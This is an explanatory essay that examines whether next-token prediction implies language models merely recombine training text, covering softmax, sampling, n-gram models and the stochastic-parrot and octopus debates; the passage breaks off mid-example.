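# Does next-token training mean that a language model only recombines words?

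## What next-token training is and what it produces

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and in the first and largest stage of their training they learn only to make this prediction. Many people argue that a system that has only learned to predict the next piece of text has merely "probabilistic" output, and so it can only recombine words from the text it learned from. Much of the dispute over this conclusion depends on details of how the prediction and the training work.

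Next-word prediction is older than the neural networks that now do it. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden text letter by letter to measure how much information English carries. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the term "language model" to Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM, which built such models between 1975 and 1985 by counting word sequences. Neural networks later took over the task, and since 2017 most of them have used a design called the transformer.

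### From a context to a next-token distribution

Before a model can process text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary. The splits don't always fall where a linguist would put them. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokenizer keeps the number 940 whole but splits 941 into 9 and 41. They think this quirk explains much of why language models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. Because small tokens can spell out any string of letters, a model can write a word that never appears in its training text. The examples below use whole words for ease of reading.

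The tokens that stand before the point of prediction are the context. In current models the context can run to hundreds of thousands of words. The network is a function from a context to a next-token distribution, that is, a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary that add up to 1. It works in two steps. First it computes a score for every token, which can be any number, positive or negative. Then a fixed formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

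p(token) = e^(score of the token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Jurafsky and Martin work through this calculation for the context "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary reduced to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising *e* to these powers gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which total about 7.49, so the probability of "all" is 3.32/7.49, or 0.44. The other probabilities are 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

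Up to this point nothing random has happened, and the same context yields the same list.

### Picking one token

Generating text requires a separate step that picks one token from the list. The program adds that token to the end of the context, runs the network on the longer context, and picks again. If the program picks "all" after "So long and thanks for", the next distribution in the textbook's example gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" a probability of 0.17. The model therefore predicts each later token partly from its own earlier output. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, don't change while it generates text.

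The simplest rule is to always take the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same continuation every time for the same context. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the text it produces is generic and often repetitive, and most systems instead use sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. For example, the four words can be laid along a line from 0 to 1, with "all" covering 0 to 0.44, "the" 0.44 to 0.77, "your" 0.77 to 0.92, and "that" 0.92 to 1. A random number of 0.60 then picks "the" because it falls between 0.44 and 0.77.

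Plain sampling sometimes picks a token that makes no sense in context. Each such token has a tiny probability, but the vocabulary contains so many of them that their probabilities add up. If they total 2 per cent at every step, the chance of picking at least one in a 100-token passage is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. Any such token then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

The usual remedy is a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and shifts probability towards the most likely words, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The effect on the same four words is as follows.

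| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The network and its scores are the same in every column, so changing the temperature changes how varied the text is without changing anything the model has learned.

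### The loss and what it does to the weights

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The text supplies its own answers, since the token that actually comes next is already there, and nobody has to label anything. The measure of error is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

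loss = −ln p(actual next token)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats, 0.01 gives 4.605, and 1 gives zero. Each halving of the probability adds 0.693 nats. The formula contains no term for whether the text is true, useful or original.

When several continuations are possible, this penalty is lowest on average if the model gives each one a probability equal to how often it occurs in that context. Suppose that in a large body of text, a certain context is followed by "all" 60 per cent of the time and by "the" the other 40 per cent. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673 nats. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a lower loss whenever the next word is "all", but its average loss is 0.984 nats because its loss is 2.303 nats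 whenever the word is "the".

Training starts with random weights, so the model's predictions are initially no better than chance. The program feeds in a stretch of text and computes a loss at every position, using the real preceding text as context rather than the model's own predictions. It averages these losses and works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the average. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Pre-training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, on many batches of text.

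Suppose that the text after "So long and thanks for" does continue with "all", which had a probability of 0.44, for a loss of 0.81. To lower the loss, the score of "all" has to rise in proportion to 1 − 0.44, and every other score has to fall in proportion to its token's probability. With a step size of 0.1, the score of "all" rises from 1.2 to 1.256 and that of "the" falls from 0.9 to 0.867, with smaller drops for the other two. The probability of "all" is now 0.46 and the loss 0.77. The scores change even though "all" was already the most probable token, because any probability below 1 leaves some loss. In a real network, the training program can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. Since the same weights are used in every context, a correction made on one sentence also shifts the predictions for others.

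Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers) and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In such a run, the model trains on most of the text once or a few times. Repetition is becoming more common because the stock of public human writing is growing more slowly than developers' demand for it. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the effect of repetition in models of 23 to 361 million parameters, which are small by commercial standards. On its second pass, a token contributed between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five passes when the training text was short relative to the size of the model, and after about ten when it was plentiful. Makers of closed models don't publish such details. Famous passages recur more often than most text because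 many different web pages quote them.

### A model made of counts

An n-gram model is a useful comparison because it really does work by looking up which words followed which. It predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words in a body of text. The smallest useful version, the bigram model, looks only at the last word. Jurafsky and Martin build one from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Counting every neighbouring pair, with the start and end of each sentence treated as words, gives this table.

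| Word | What followed it, and how often | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | I 2, Sam 1 | I 0.67, Sam 0.33 |
| I | am 2, do 1 | am 0.67, do 0.33 |
| am | Sam 1, (end) 1 | Sam 0.50, (end) 0.50 |
| Sam | I 1, (end) 1 | I 0.50, (end) 0.50 |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and, ham | one follower each, once | that follower 1.00 |

That is the entire model. After "I" it predicts "am" with a probability of two thirds, because "am" followed "I" in two cases out of three. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so "I am Sam" has a probability of 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.11. The model can also produce sentences that are not among the three, though each pair of neighbouring words in them comes from the table. For example, "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.06, since every later step is certain.

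The sentence "I like green eggs and ham" is acceptable English, and all six of its words are in the vocabulary. But "like" never followed "I" in the three sentences, so the pair has a probability of 0. The whole sentence therefore has a probability of 0 too, and the loss at "like" is infinite. The standard fix, called smoothing, moves some probability from pairs that occurred to pairs that did not. Its simplest form adds 1 to every count. There are eleven possible followers (ten words and the end of the sentence), so "like" after "I" now gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(3 + 11), or about 0.07. But "eggs" after "I" gets the same probability, because the table has no information that distinguishes a plausible new pair from an absurd one. Better forms of smoothing exist, but they also have to work from counts.

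Longer contexts improve prediction. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million other words from the paper. The average loss was 6.87 nats per word for a model that ignored context, 5.14 for one that used the preceding word, and 4.69 for one that used the preceding two. (The textbook reports these as perplexities of 962, 170 and 109; perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss.) But longer word sequences are rarer, so as the context grows, the table gets emptier and the output gets closer to copying. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows some 844 million possible pairs and far more sequences of four. When a model that looked three words back generated imitation Shakespeare, it produced the words "It cannot be but so", which are in *King John*. The table contained only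 six continuations of "It cannot be".

A neural network stores weights that it uses for every prediction, rather than a table of counts. It uses these weights to compute a score for any context, including one that never occurred in its training text, so it can score "I like" and "I eggs" differently even if neither pair occurred in that text.

### Base models and post-training

A base model is one that has had only pre-training, and it continues text. Given a question, it will often answer, because answers often follow questions on the web, but it may instead write another question if the context resembles a list of them. All later training is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning on examples of requests with good responses, preference alignment on pairs of responses where one was judged better, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program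 can check. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss and changes the text, whereas the other two use a different measure of success, so a claim about "next-token training" fits a base model more exactly than a chatbot. However, developers use "base" somewhat loosely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes a "midtraining" stage that comes after pre-training but still counts towards the base model. This stage uses 100 billion selected tokens, including synthetic mathematics and worked reasoning, so even a model called "base" may have been trained on text that somebody prepared to teach particular skills.

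## Writing the argument out and choosing which claim to test

Most people state the argument in a sentence or two. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, for example, a language model "knows nothing more than probabilistic information about sequences of words" in its training text, so no meaning lies behind what it writes. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Pre-training teaches the model only to predict the next token.
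2. So the trained model is only a next-token predictor.
3. So it picks its words by their probability.
4. So it only recombines words from its training text, according to how they occurred together there.

Step 1 is a fact about base models, though not about most chatbots, which have had post-training as well.

Step 2 is true by construction if "next-token predictor" describes just a model's input and output. But people who say "only" usually mean that nothing happens between input and output except a lookup of which words tend to follow which. That is a claim about the network's inner workings, and step 1 doesn't establish it. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy.

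In step 3, "probability" could mean the number the network computes for a word in this context, or how often the word followed the same words in the training text. In the first sense, step 3 is true of any model that samples. In the second sense, it is true of an n-gram model, but someone would have to show that it is true of a neural network.

Step 4 is an inference on any reading. It needs a further premise, rarely stated, that the only way to get a probability for the next word is to count which words occurred together. The bigram model built from three sentences about Sam and green eggs works this way, but a predictor doesn't have to. Suppose a training text contains 2,000 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each with its answer, and treat each answer as one token. One program stores the 2,000 answers in a table, and another adds the numbers. Both give the right answer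 a probability of 1 on every sum in the text, so both have a loss of zero there. On a sum that isn't in the text, the table has no entry. If the first program then spreads its probability evenly over the 199 possible answers, its loss is 5.29 nats, while the second program's loss is still zero.

Both programs predict the next token and pick words by probability, but only the one with the table recombines its training text. The example doesn't show which of them a real network resembles, so somebody has to examine the network or its output.

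### What the critics have said

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the computational linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Most of their paper is about the costs of ever larger models, the biases in web text and the harm that fluent machine text can do. They define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, which includes models that predict the next token and models that fill in a missing word from the text on both sides.

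In the paper's best-known sentence, Bender and colleagues describe such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. They say it relies on probabilistic information about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The sentence makes two separate claims about the output: where it comes from and what it lacks.

They distinguish large models from n-gram models, which usually look at five words or fewer, whereas transformers use much longer contexts and can stay on topic for paragraphs. They also find it interesting to ask what such models learn about the structure of language. This passage is about readers, who form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person meant, even if nobody wrote it. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor is about not being fooled by well-formed English when the computer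 has only reproduced patterns.

The paper also states that a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reads the passage sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜* and considers these claims separately. He agrees about intent, since a language model has no message of its own to send. He would allow that it has a kind of model of its own closed world, made from the way people talk, though this is different from tracking the state of the real world. A model could thus lack intent and still compute something about the world. He finds the claim about the reader hardest to accept, because developers work hard to fit the output to an imagined reader. The reason the 2021 paper gives for its claims is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio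 notes an easy rebuttal, that much of the web consists of people doing just that, and answers that the text records their words but not the intention behind them.

Bender returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), where she calls it a description and not a hypothesis. If it describes only how developers build and train these systems, no new ability of a model can refute it, but nobody can use it to predict what a model will be unable to do. The 2021 paper, however, also describes the output as a haphazard joining of sequences observed in the training text, and people can check that claim.

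Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, explains the phrase in *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026). She applies it to language models, but not to the larger AI systems that developers build around them. She says models aren't designed to play back text verbatim, but "parrot smaller spans of text" that are probable continuations of what came before. She also says the phrase was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. She is right that this reasoning is bad, but its flaw isn't evidence that models lack intelligence, so it doesn't support step 4.

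Popular writing merges the steps of the argument. Tyler Austin Harper's *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, which The Atlantic published in June 2025, calls language models "probability gadgets" that write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Harper also holds that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, a claim that The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* disputes. His contrast between thinking and guessing assumes that a system can't use thinking to make its guesses. But the people who guessed Shannon's hidden text letter by letter made statistically informed guesses using everything they knew about English and the world. Their example shows that guessing the next piece of a text doesn't rule out thinking, though it doesn't show that a language model thinks. The blogger jsr6720,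 in *ai and the man behind the curtain*, quotes Harper's sentence and admits that "statistically chained words" is an oversimplification, but still thinks that it captures the essential point.

Newspapers often make a stronger claim than the 2021 paper does. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) says the phrase means that a chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most probable in each conversation and understands nothing of what it says. El País's *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) likewise says that models repeat their training data probabilistically. In the same interview, Bender makes a different point, that languages have form and meaning and that language models manipulate only the form.

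Her lectures and articles contain the other steps too. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) says that such a model "learns" only what is likely to come next, which is the strong reading of step 2. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) refer to "probabilistic automation systems" whose limitations make them fundamentally different from human cognition. Their article is mainly about the words that journalists and companies use, and much of its advice would hold whether or not step 4 is true.

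### Four claims in "only stitches words"

People who say that a model only stitches words together may be making any of four claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model reproduces its training text word for word | Long passages of output that appear nowhere in the training text |
| Joining | The model joins shorter sequences from its training text according to how often they occurred together | Reliably correct output that depends on a relation found in none of the sequences; predictions that no count of word sequences can match |
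| Surface patterns | The model can write new sequences, but it uses only regularities among words and has no model of the subject | Internal activations that track the subject, with output that changes as predicted when researchers alter them |
| Meaning | Whatever the model computes, its words mean nothing to it | This depends on the definition of meaning |

The copying claim is true of some output. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) warns that users can get a model to reproduce specific information from its training data, and cites work in which larger models were more susceptible to this than smaller ones. But neither Bender nor Mitchell says that all output is copied, and one long original passage would disprove that claim. It is more useful to test how much a model copies, and under what conditions. Researchers can only do this if they can search the training text, which the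 makers of closed models don't allow.

The joining claim is the closest to what "stitching" suggests, and together with the copying claim it makes up the recombination claim. What it means depends on how long the sequences have to be. If a single token counts, every possible text is a recombination, and no evidence could count against the claim. If the sequences have to be 20 words long, most ordinary sentences are counterexamples. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify the length of the pieces and the rule that joins them. The rule matters more, since people also write new things out of familiar phrases. On the joining claim, the model puts two pieces next to each other because they, or pieces like them, occurred together in the training text. A person who writes down the sum of two numbers also uses familiar digits, but chooses them by adding.

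A language model with a context of fixed maximum length is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state, if the whole context counts as the state. This weakens the reply, made by some defenders of language models, that a transformer isn't a Markov chain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are 10^5000 such states. No body of text could fill a table of that size, so the model must compute its probabilities for nearly all of them in some other way. The term "Markov chain" fits both a table of counts and a program that adds numbers, so applying it to a model doesn't show whether the model only recombines words.

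The claim about surface patterns is harder to refute, because a model that never repeats a sequence could still rely on them. For example, it might have learned that a certain kind of question usually has a certain kind of answer. The 2021 paper relies on evidence of this sort when it states that no actual language understanding takes place in such models. In one study it cites, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, could choose which of two statements connects a reason to a conclusion. BERT chose correctly in up to 77 per cent of cases, only three points below untrained people. But Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. They then added a copy of each problem with the conclusion negated and the correct answer switched, so these words no longer favoured either answer. On the new problems, BERT did no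 better than chance.

This is good evidence that BERT used a surface pattern on that task. BERT had about 340 million parameters and doesn't generate text the way GPT models do, so the result doesn't show how later models would perform, but the same method can be used to test them. If a model's score collapses when researchers remove a verbal cue and leave the problem otherwise the same, the model was relying on the cue. If the score holds up, that is weaker evidence that the model isn't using surface patterns, because there may be other cues that nobody has noticed. Tests of what happens inside the network therefore matter for this claim. The claim also has to be tested one subject at a time, since a model might keep track of the pieces in a board game and have nothing similar for medicine.

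People also use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to make other objections: that a model's weights are fixed after training, so it can't permanently learn from a conversation; that it has no goals of its own; that it isn't conscious; or that nobody can hold it responsible for what it writes. Salvaggio, for example, takes the phrase to mean systems that write fluently without informed intention or accountability. The 2021 paper also proposes testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

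These objections may be serious, but they don't address whether a model only recombines text. A model that never reused a phrase could still be unaccountable. A clerk who assembles letters entirely from stock paragraphs is recombining text, yet the clerk is conscious and answerable for the result. Critics who move between these objections and step 4 can appear to agree with each other even though they would accept quite different evidence.

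### Meaning and the octopus

The 2021 paper supports the claim about meaning with a separate argument, taken from Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Bender and Koller first define form as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the speech organs, and meaning as the relationship between a linguistic form and something external to language. Bender (2024) repeats these definitions in slides for a lecture to linguists. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs of an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by using the expression. They define understanding an expression as recovering the intent from it.

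They place conventional meaning between the two. It is the meaning an expression has in all its uses. "It's cold in here" has one conventional meaning, but one speaker may say it to ask someone to close a window and another to complain about the rent. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, explains that even conventional meaning has to be interpreted against some external system, such as objects and sensory input. On this view, the forms themselves don't contain meanings.

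The argument then needs only two premises: meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, and a language model's training data contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn this relation, because the data contains only one side of it.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which can't see either island, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A invents a catapult for coconuts and sends instructions for building one, the octopus can reply that it's a cool idea, since B has often said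 such things. But it couldn't build the catapult or suggest an improvement after trying it. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything beyond the cable.

This argument doesn't depend on next-token prediction. BERT fills in gaps instead of predicting the next token, yet Bender and colleagues apply the conclusion to it too. The argument doesn't depend on probability either, since it applies equally to a model that uses greedy decoding. Conversely, developers could use next-token prediction to train a network on more than form, by mixing text with tokens that encode photographs or the movements of a robot arm. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with such data, to the extent that the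 data represents what speakers intend.

So the claim about meaning depends on what a model has access to during training. Showing that a model predicts the next token probabilistically does not by itself support that claim. And even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that the model recombines word sequences. The octopus in the story generalises beyond the messages it has seen by noticing which words appear in similar contexts.

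### Replies to the octopus argument

The bear story combines a claim about what the octopus knows with a testable forecast of what it will fail to do. Bender and Koller offered a simpler test in an appendix. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals" several times, and it didn't get the answer. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model because arithmetic, too, is something outside language that words have to be connected to.

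The forecast failed the same year, when GPT-3 appeared. The original version of GPT-3 had only next-token training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave it a few solved examples followed by a new problem. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The search could have missed sums written in an unusual way, but copying is unlikely to explain a success rate of 80 per cent.

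Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that a right answer is not the same as understanding, and that GPT-3 had learned to manipulate number words without knowing what numbers are. This is consistent, but if no answer could ever show understanding, then the octopus's failure with the bear wasn't evidence that it lacked understanding. The argument then depends entirely on its definitions and on the premise that nobody can learn meaning from form alone.

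In slides on the same argument, Bender supports that premise with evidence about children. Bender says that babies can't learn a language from television or radio alone, and that interaction is the key. This shows that human infants need more than the sound of speech, but it is weaker evidence about what is possible in principle. Children have other ways to learn and little reason to study a broadcast, and no child hears trillions of words.

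In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition and argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. People understand many words that stand for nothing they could point to, such as "Tuesday". Most of what anyone knows about Tuesday is its place in the week and what people do on that day. A model could learn such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell from a model's architecture, training data or training objective whether it has meaning, and that researchers have to look at how its internal states relate to each other. If they are right, an argument that starts from step 1 can't reach a conclusion about meaning.

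A difficulty with this reply is that the relations between the names of the days don't determine which day "Tuesday" refers to. Those relations would stay the same if every name moved along by one day. Text contains many other relations, including dates and reports of events, but it isn't obvious that they could ever determine which one thing in the world a word refers to.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a way to supply that tie in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. The text that a model learns from has a similar history, since its writers had seen elms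 or had learned the word from people who had. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to things, even though the model has never encountered them.

Their conclusion is only about reference, which is a narrower subject than Bender and Koller's. A model's "elm" could refer to elms even if the model couldn't work out what a speaker wanted to achieve by mentioning one. One can also dispute whether a model belongs to a language community in the way Putnam did. A real parrot that says "elm" learned the sound from English speakers, but few people would say it is talking about trees.

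Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the octopus and parrot arguments assume what they set out to prove. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, he argues that if human thought takes place in a network of neurons, it is "essentially stochastic" too. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a lack of meaning from randomness, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller. Their objection is that the octopus has only ever had contact with messages, whereas human brains have senses and bodies.

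Experiments can test the joining and surface-pattern claims, because both are specific claims about how a model produces its output, but no experiment on a model can decide which of these theories of meaning is right. The results would count as evidence about meaning only for someone who already holds a theory like Piantadosi and Hill's, in which the relations between internal states matter to meaning. On Bender and Koller's definition, a model trained on text alone could pass every such test and still understand nothing.

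## Fixing what "probabilistic" means

Whether a model that picks its words by probability must be recombining them depends on what "probability" refers to. The word "stochastic" is no clearer. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes Ben Zimmer's history of the word, which traces it to a Greek adjective meaning "based on guesswork". In 1662 the theologian John Owen wrote of the "stocastick faculty", the power of conjecture. In 1923 the statistician A. A. Chuprov used "stochastical" for anything based on probability theory, and today's definition is "randomly determined". These meanings are easy to confuse but distinct, since a person can make a careful guess or calculate a probability without doing anything at random.

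People who call language models probabilistic use the word in at least six senses. A description that fits every possible system gives no information about language models in particular, so this table's third column matters as much as its second.

| Sense | Is it true of a language model? | Does it exclude any system? | Does it support the recombination claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: the network produces a list of probabilities | Yes | No, since a system that is always certain can give one option a probability of 1 | No |
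| Sampling: a program draws each token at random | Yes at most settings, but not with greedy decoding | Yes, any system without randomness | No |
| Frequency: the numbers are proportions counted in the training text | True of n-gram models; for a neural network, researchers have to measure it | Yes, any system that gets its numbers another way | Yes |
| Whole context: the numbers estimate what comes next, given everything in the context | Yes, with errors | Only systems that predict badly | No |
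| Confidence: the numbers show how likely an answer is to be correct | Sometimes, mostly for base models | Yes, any system whose numbers don't match its success rate | No |
| Chance: an answer is right only by luck | True for some questions and false for many others | Yes, any system that answers reliably | Indirectly, since lucky answers wouldn't need any other explanation |

### A list of probabilities and a random draw

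In the output sense, "probabilistic" describes the form of an answer, and any system that writes text can give its answers in that form. If someone could say how likely a novelist was to write each possible book, simple division would give the probability of every next word after every opening. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, from a purely statistical perspective, the view of language models as autocomplete matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

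Suppose a program that treats digits as tokens is connected to a pocket calculator, and its context is "58 + 47 =". The calculator works out the sum, 105, and the program gives "1" a probability of 1 and every other digit a probability of 0. Once "1" is in the context, the program does the same for "0", and then for "5". A softmax can't produce exactly 1 from finite scores, but it can come very close. If the right digit has a score of 20 and the other nine have scores of 0, the right digit gets a probability of about 0.99999998.

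This program predicts the next token by outputting a list of probabilities, but it has no training text to recombine. It also has to finish the sum before it writes the first digit, because without the 1 carried from 8 + 7, the answer would begin with 9. Any method can therefore produce a list of probabilities, so the list is not evidence that a language model only recombines words.

The sampling sense is narrower, because it excludes systems that always give the same output for the same input. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains "stochastic" with a starting hand in Texas hold 'em poker. Nobody can predict whether the next hand will be two aces, but over many hands the proportion settles at 1 in 221, because 6 of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards are two aces. A mathematician can work this out without counting past hands, so drawing at random doesn't have to involve frequencies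 that anyone has counted.

A text generator can be random without recombining text, and vice versa. Suppose the calculator program has a fault and gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, with the other 0.1 spread over the wrong digits. If it samples each digit, it gets a three-digit answer right about 73 per cent of the time. Its output is now random, but it still has no text to recombine. The bigram model built from three sentences about Sam and green eggs recombines text without being random. It always continues "do" with "not like green eggs and ham", and it copies all six words from those sentences.

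Neither critics nor defenders of language models believe that a user could stop a model from being a parrot by setting the temperature to 0, so they don't think random sampling is what makes a model a parrot. Margaret Mitchell also calls the training stochastic, since the usual form of gradient descent works on randomly chosen batches of text. But developers train networks to recognise faces in the same way, and could train one to add numbers, so this kind of training doesn't show that a model only recombines words.

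### Where the frequency sense came from

The frequency sense supports the recombination claim, unlike the output and sampling senses. If a model's probabilities are just proportions counted in its training text, it can only continue a phrase in ways the phrase has continued there. The earliest language models worked this way.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made several imitations of English by hand. To make one that copied the frequencies of letter pairs, he opened a book at random and picked a letter. He turned to another page, read until he found that letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. He then repeated the search with the new letter. This method works without a table of frequencies, because a letter that follows "t" twice as often as another will also turn up twice as often in the search. The result begins "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE".

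When Shannon did the same with whole words, the output began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". This is literal stitching, since every pair of neighbouring words came from a book. He noticed that such samples make reasonable sense over about twice the range the method uses. He used only pairs, but many sequences of four or more words would fit into an ordinary sentence, and he thought that one sequence of ten was "not at all unreasonable". This supports one of the critics' points, that text can look better than the method behind it. He stopped at pairs because longer sequences would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

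Shannon defined a stochastic process as any system that produces a sequence of symbols governed by a set of probabilities, and gave written English, German and Chinese as examples. By that definition, people's writing is stochastic too. He also called meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting a message, while noting that messages often have meaning. He could therefore describe a telegram by its probabilities without implying that the sender meant nothing by it.

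In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky used the frequency sense to argue against statistical models of grammar. He compared the sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. The sentence is grammatical, though it makes no sense, and the reversed version is ungrammatical. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no part of either had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule out both for the same reason, since each would have a frequency of zero.

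Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a probabilistic model must give unseen events zero probability. A model does so if its probabilities are the raw proportions in its data, but smoothing gives some probability to events that never occurred. One of the earliest smoothing methods, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's example.

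As the simplest smoothing also fails to separate a plausible new pair of words from an absurd one, Pereira used a different kind of model. It still predicts each word from the one before, but by way of 16 hidden classes:

p(next word | word) = sum over the 16 classes of p(class | word) × p(next word | class)

The model learns the classes from the training text. A standard procedure starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts both sets of probabilities to fit the word pairs in that text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" leads to a certain class with probability 0.8 because the words after "green" resemble the words after "new" and "good". If "ideas" has probability 0.001 in that class, then "ideas" after "green" gets at least 0.0008, even if "ideas" never followed "green" in the training text. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of pairs has 100 million entries, but this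 model has only about 320,000 numbers, so words have to share what the model learns about them.

Pereira trained the model on newspaper text and found that it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed version. Both probabilities are tiny, and this is only one pair of sentences, but it was the pair that Chomsky had said no statistical model could separate. The result doesn't show that grammar is a matter of probability, and linguists still argue about that. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, by Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, responds to a 2017 proposal by Lau, Clark and Lappin that the probabilities of word strings could be the basis of an adequate theory of grammar.

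The recombination argument assumes, as Pereira found Chomsky's did, that a model that works with probabilities must work with counts of word sequences. Pereira's model, with only 16 classes, is a counterexample to that assumption. But it learned only how words pattern with other words, and nothing about ideas or sleep, so it doesn't refute the claim that models use surface patterns.

### Predicting from the whole context

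The whole-context sense describes what training improves, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how likely each token is to come next, given everything in the context. Kalai and colleagues give a short example of how this differs from counting the last few words:

- She lost it and was completely out of …
- He lost it and was completely out of …

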